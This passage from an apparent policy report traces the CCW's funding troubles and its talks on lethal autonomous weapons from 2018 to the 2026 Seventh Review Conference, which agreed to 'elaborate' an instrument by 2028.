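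A reserve would have been easier to accept and more useful to the expert group, which could have met without waiting for debtors to pay. The parties to the treaty against anti-personnel mines took a step in this direction in December 2017, when they added a 15 percent contingency to the cost estimates for their 2018 meeting (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2018). If a meeting costs $100,000, the parties are billed $115,000, and the organisers can still cover the cost if about 13 percent of the billed money never arrives.

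The CCW's new rules provided no such margin. Its budget matched the expected cost, and the account had to hold the whole amount, so one unpaid contribution could cause a meeting to miss its deadline. The states parties promised to keep the measures under regular review and asked Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, who would chair the 2018 annual meeting, to look for further ways to put the secretariat on a stable footing.

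## Meeting time, money and mandate from 2018 to 2026

The new payment rules had mixed results in 2018, their first year. The expert group met for all ten of its planned days, five in April and five in August, but the CCW ran out of money to pay its secretariat.

### Ten days of talks and no money for staff

The expert group's 2018 report, which the United Nations published that October, went a little further than the previous year's conclusions by listing ten possible guiding principles. One was that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons throughout a weapon's life cycle, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Others covered hacking and the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapons, and one discouraged states from treating the technology as if it were human. The group affirmed the list without prejudice to later discussions, so agreeing to it did not commit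 any state to a treaty.

Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Other delegations preferred a political declaration or more work on applying existing law, and some saw no need for new legal measures. The group recommended another ten days of meetings in 2019 under the same 2016 decision. Its report mentioned a suggestion for "rationalizing" the number of days, which probably meant reducing it.

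The Arms Control Association's *As 2020 Dawns, Disarmament Treaties Face Financial Hardship* reports that the Implementation Support Unit suspended its functions in 2018 because there was no money to pay its staff. The states parties considered dismantling the unit.

The rules adopted in November 2017 did little to prevent this. The strictest, the 90-day rule, applied to meetings but not to salaries, which fall due all year, even when few contributions have arrived. Because meetings and staff were on separate budget lines, the CCW may have been able to afford ten days of talks on autonomous weapons in a year when it could not keep its secretariat running. Officials from the UN's disarmament office served as secretaries at both sessions.

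### Seven days for 2019

The next annual meeting took place on 21–23 November 2018. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2018) includes a report on the convention's finances and on making the secretariat more stable, the task the states parties had given Jānis Kārkliņš a year earlier.

None of the 88 participating states objected to continuing the autonomous weapons talks, but they gave the expert group seven days for 2019 instead of the ten it had recommended. In *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed Russia alone for the reduction. The meeting ended at 11.55 on the Friday night. It scheduled sessions for 25–29 March and 20–21 August under a new chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of Macedonia, but set no clear objective for them.

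Politics seems a likelier cause of the cut than money, although money would have been a plausible reason given the state of the secretariat. Less than three months earlier, Russia had joined the consensus for ten days, and the other states were apparently willing to help pay for the extra days. Russia also opposed a treaty, as did Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States. The campaign's account does not mention money, but the campaign was hardly a neutral observer, and its press release gave no Russian explanation.

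The 2017 decision had made the schedule depend on the CCW's finances, which had seemed to be the threat to the talks. A year later, one state's objection alone reduced the group's meeting time by three days. The campaign concluded that governments might need to negotiate elsewhere, as they had for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

### Budgeting for what states actually pay

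In October 2019, Yann Hwang, who chaired that year's meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, spoke to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on behalf of four treaties, including the CCW. He complained of "unacceptable cost-cutting measures", such as meetings without interpretation and documents without translation, and warned that some support units might not survive.

By then the CCW had begun to change how it set its budgets. According to the Arms Control Association, the CCW and the Biological Weapons Convention both adopted rules tying the annual budget to the average income they had received over the previous three years. Before that, they had budgeted for the amount they billed, as though everyone would pay.

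As an invented example, suppose the CCW billed its members $1 million a year and received $850,000, $900,000 and $920,000 over three years. The next budget would be $890,000, the average of those receipts. Organisers would then be less likely to plan a meeting they later had to cancel, but the convention would do less work because some members did not pay.

If the bills shrank along with the budget and the same states still failed to pay, about 11 percent of the smaller total would also go unpaid, and the average would keep falling. Payments of old debts would slow the decline, as would setting bills higher than the budget, which is roughly what the mine ban treaty had done with its 15 percent contingency.

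In 2019 the CCW also created a working capital fund, a year after the Biological Weapons Convention set one up to support its secretariat. The 2017 measures had included no such reserve, but the fund depended on voluntary payments, which are less predictable than assessed contributions. A state that paid its dues on time and also contributed to the fund might in effect be covering for late payers.

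There was some evidence that these reforms worked. The Biological Weapons Convention cut its annual meeting from four days to three in 2018, then returned to four in 2019 after its reforms. Members of the CCW's expert group also agreed to schedule more time for 2020, though this only restored time they had cut earlier.

### From guiding principles to an "instrument"

At the annual meeting of November 2019, the states parties endorsed guiding principles that the expert group had drafted that August. LeGrone reports in *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW* that they also gave the group two five-day sessions in 2020 and planned further days for 2021. The group was to discuss "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty could take "normative" to mean new law, and opponents could take it to mean guidelines or better application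 of existing rules. The COVID-19 pandemic then disrupted the 2020 timetable.

At the annual meeting in November 2023, Russia objected to the participation of observers, and the states parties held the whole meeting informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* calls this unprecedented and describes the resulting mandate for autonomous weapons as another weak one. The mandate let the group formulate elements of an instrument without settling whether that instrument would be binding.

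The table shows the expert group's meeting time from 2017 to 2020, followed by the two later years when a procedural objection disrupted the meeting that decided its mandate. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

| Year | Days planned | Days held | Loss or disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 5 | Money: one session cancelled |
| 2018 | 10 | 10 | No days lost |
| 2019 | 7 | 7 | Russian objection to the recommended 10 |
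| 2020 | 10 | Fewer than 10 | Pandemic |
| 2023 | — | — | Procedural objection: annual meeting held informally |
| 2026 | — | — | Procedural objection: Review Conference began informally |

### What a meeting costs now

The United Nations' *Estimated Costs* (2025) put the cost of the five-day Seventh Review Conference at $299,100, or about $60,000 a day. The amount Brazil owed the CCW in March 2017 might have covered the entire conference, even at these later prices.

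The secretariat's staff costs for 2026 came to another $620,900, more than twice the cost of the Review Conference. The CCW would have had to pay them even if it had cancelled the whole conference, which helps explain why shortening meetings could never solve its financial problems on its own.

The United Nations was short of cash in 2025 and 2026, but there is no clear sign that this cut the CCW's meetings. The expert group adopted a report in September 2026, and the Review Conference met for all five days in November and then continued through the following night. The CCW's separate funding partly protects it from a shortfall in the UN budget, but its meetings still depend on UN staff.

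### The Seventh Review Conference

By the autumn of 2026, the main dispute was whether to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, describes both proposals in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

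On 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to advance to negotiations. Only Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. However, the resolution called for an "instrument", which need not be a treaty, so some of the 163 may have wanted less than a binding protocol. During the conference itself, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

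The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) cites reports that Russia objected to observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, and that its objections forced the discussions to become informal. On the final day, the delegation of Egypt, which is not a state party, shouted at the chair over the exclusion of several non-member countries from the negotiations.

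Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by Thursday evening, delegates had put the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". A Friday proposal for a "framework protocol" confused delegates, because the CCW is already a framework for protocols.

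Supporters of a treaty then made several concessions during the night. They accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first presuming that it would be a protocol, then dropping that presumption. At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

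The deadline is 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding.

### Why some states resisted

Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called restrictions and bans on autonomous weapons premature. In October another official, Oleg Postnikov, had said existing international law was sufficient because humanitarian law already covered such weapons. Vesti.ru's *В МИД России прокомментировали возможность запрета боевых систем с ИИ* (2026) reports that Postnikov considered further prohibitions unjustified for now and attributed calls for an immediate ban to "radically minded" states.

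The appeal to existing law is the stronger of these arguments, because a badly drafted treaty could confuse rules that all states already accept. But the old dispute over how much human control those rules require was still unresolved, and repeating that the rules apply does not settle it. The claim that new rules were premature had also become harder to defend. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that armed forces had already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Not all such weapons choose their own targets, and activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used only to a limited extent. Even so, less time remained for preventive rules than in 2017.

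The United States favoured consensus-based work towards a non-binding instrument. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, diplomats told the newspaper that Russia was filibustering while American delegates were looking for a compromise. Løvold blames both countries, but according to the summary, Russia rejected the last version containing the word "negotiate".

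According to the same summary, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement, but European and NATO states expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. The two groups overlap, which makes these descriptions hard to reconcile. Some of the confusion may arise because the European Union called for an ambitious negotiating mandate but left the instrument's legal form open.

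### "Glass half full or half empty"

Critics saw the result as another delay. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said states could negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Before the conference, the campaign had urged states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, saying such a mandate would be a "meaningless waste of resources".

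Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Tired negotiators told NPR that the compromise was better than nothing and showed that United Nations disarmament talks could still work (*Killer robots*, 2026).

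The new mandate is an advance on the one renewed in November 2017. Under the earlier mandate, the expert group had to explore options, with no deadline for an agreement, while states must now try to produce a text by 2028. But the word "elaborate" lets a government take part for two years without accepting that the result should be law. The critics' deeper complaint is about consensus, because each state party could have blocked the final text even under a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Løvold argues that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

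According to EconoTimes, the conference's draft final report approved estimated costs for the expert group in 2027 and put autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of a 2028 meeting of the states parties.
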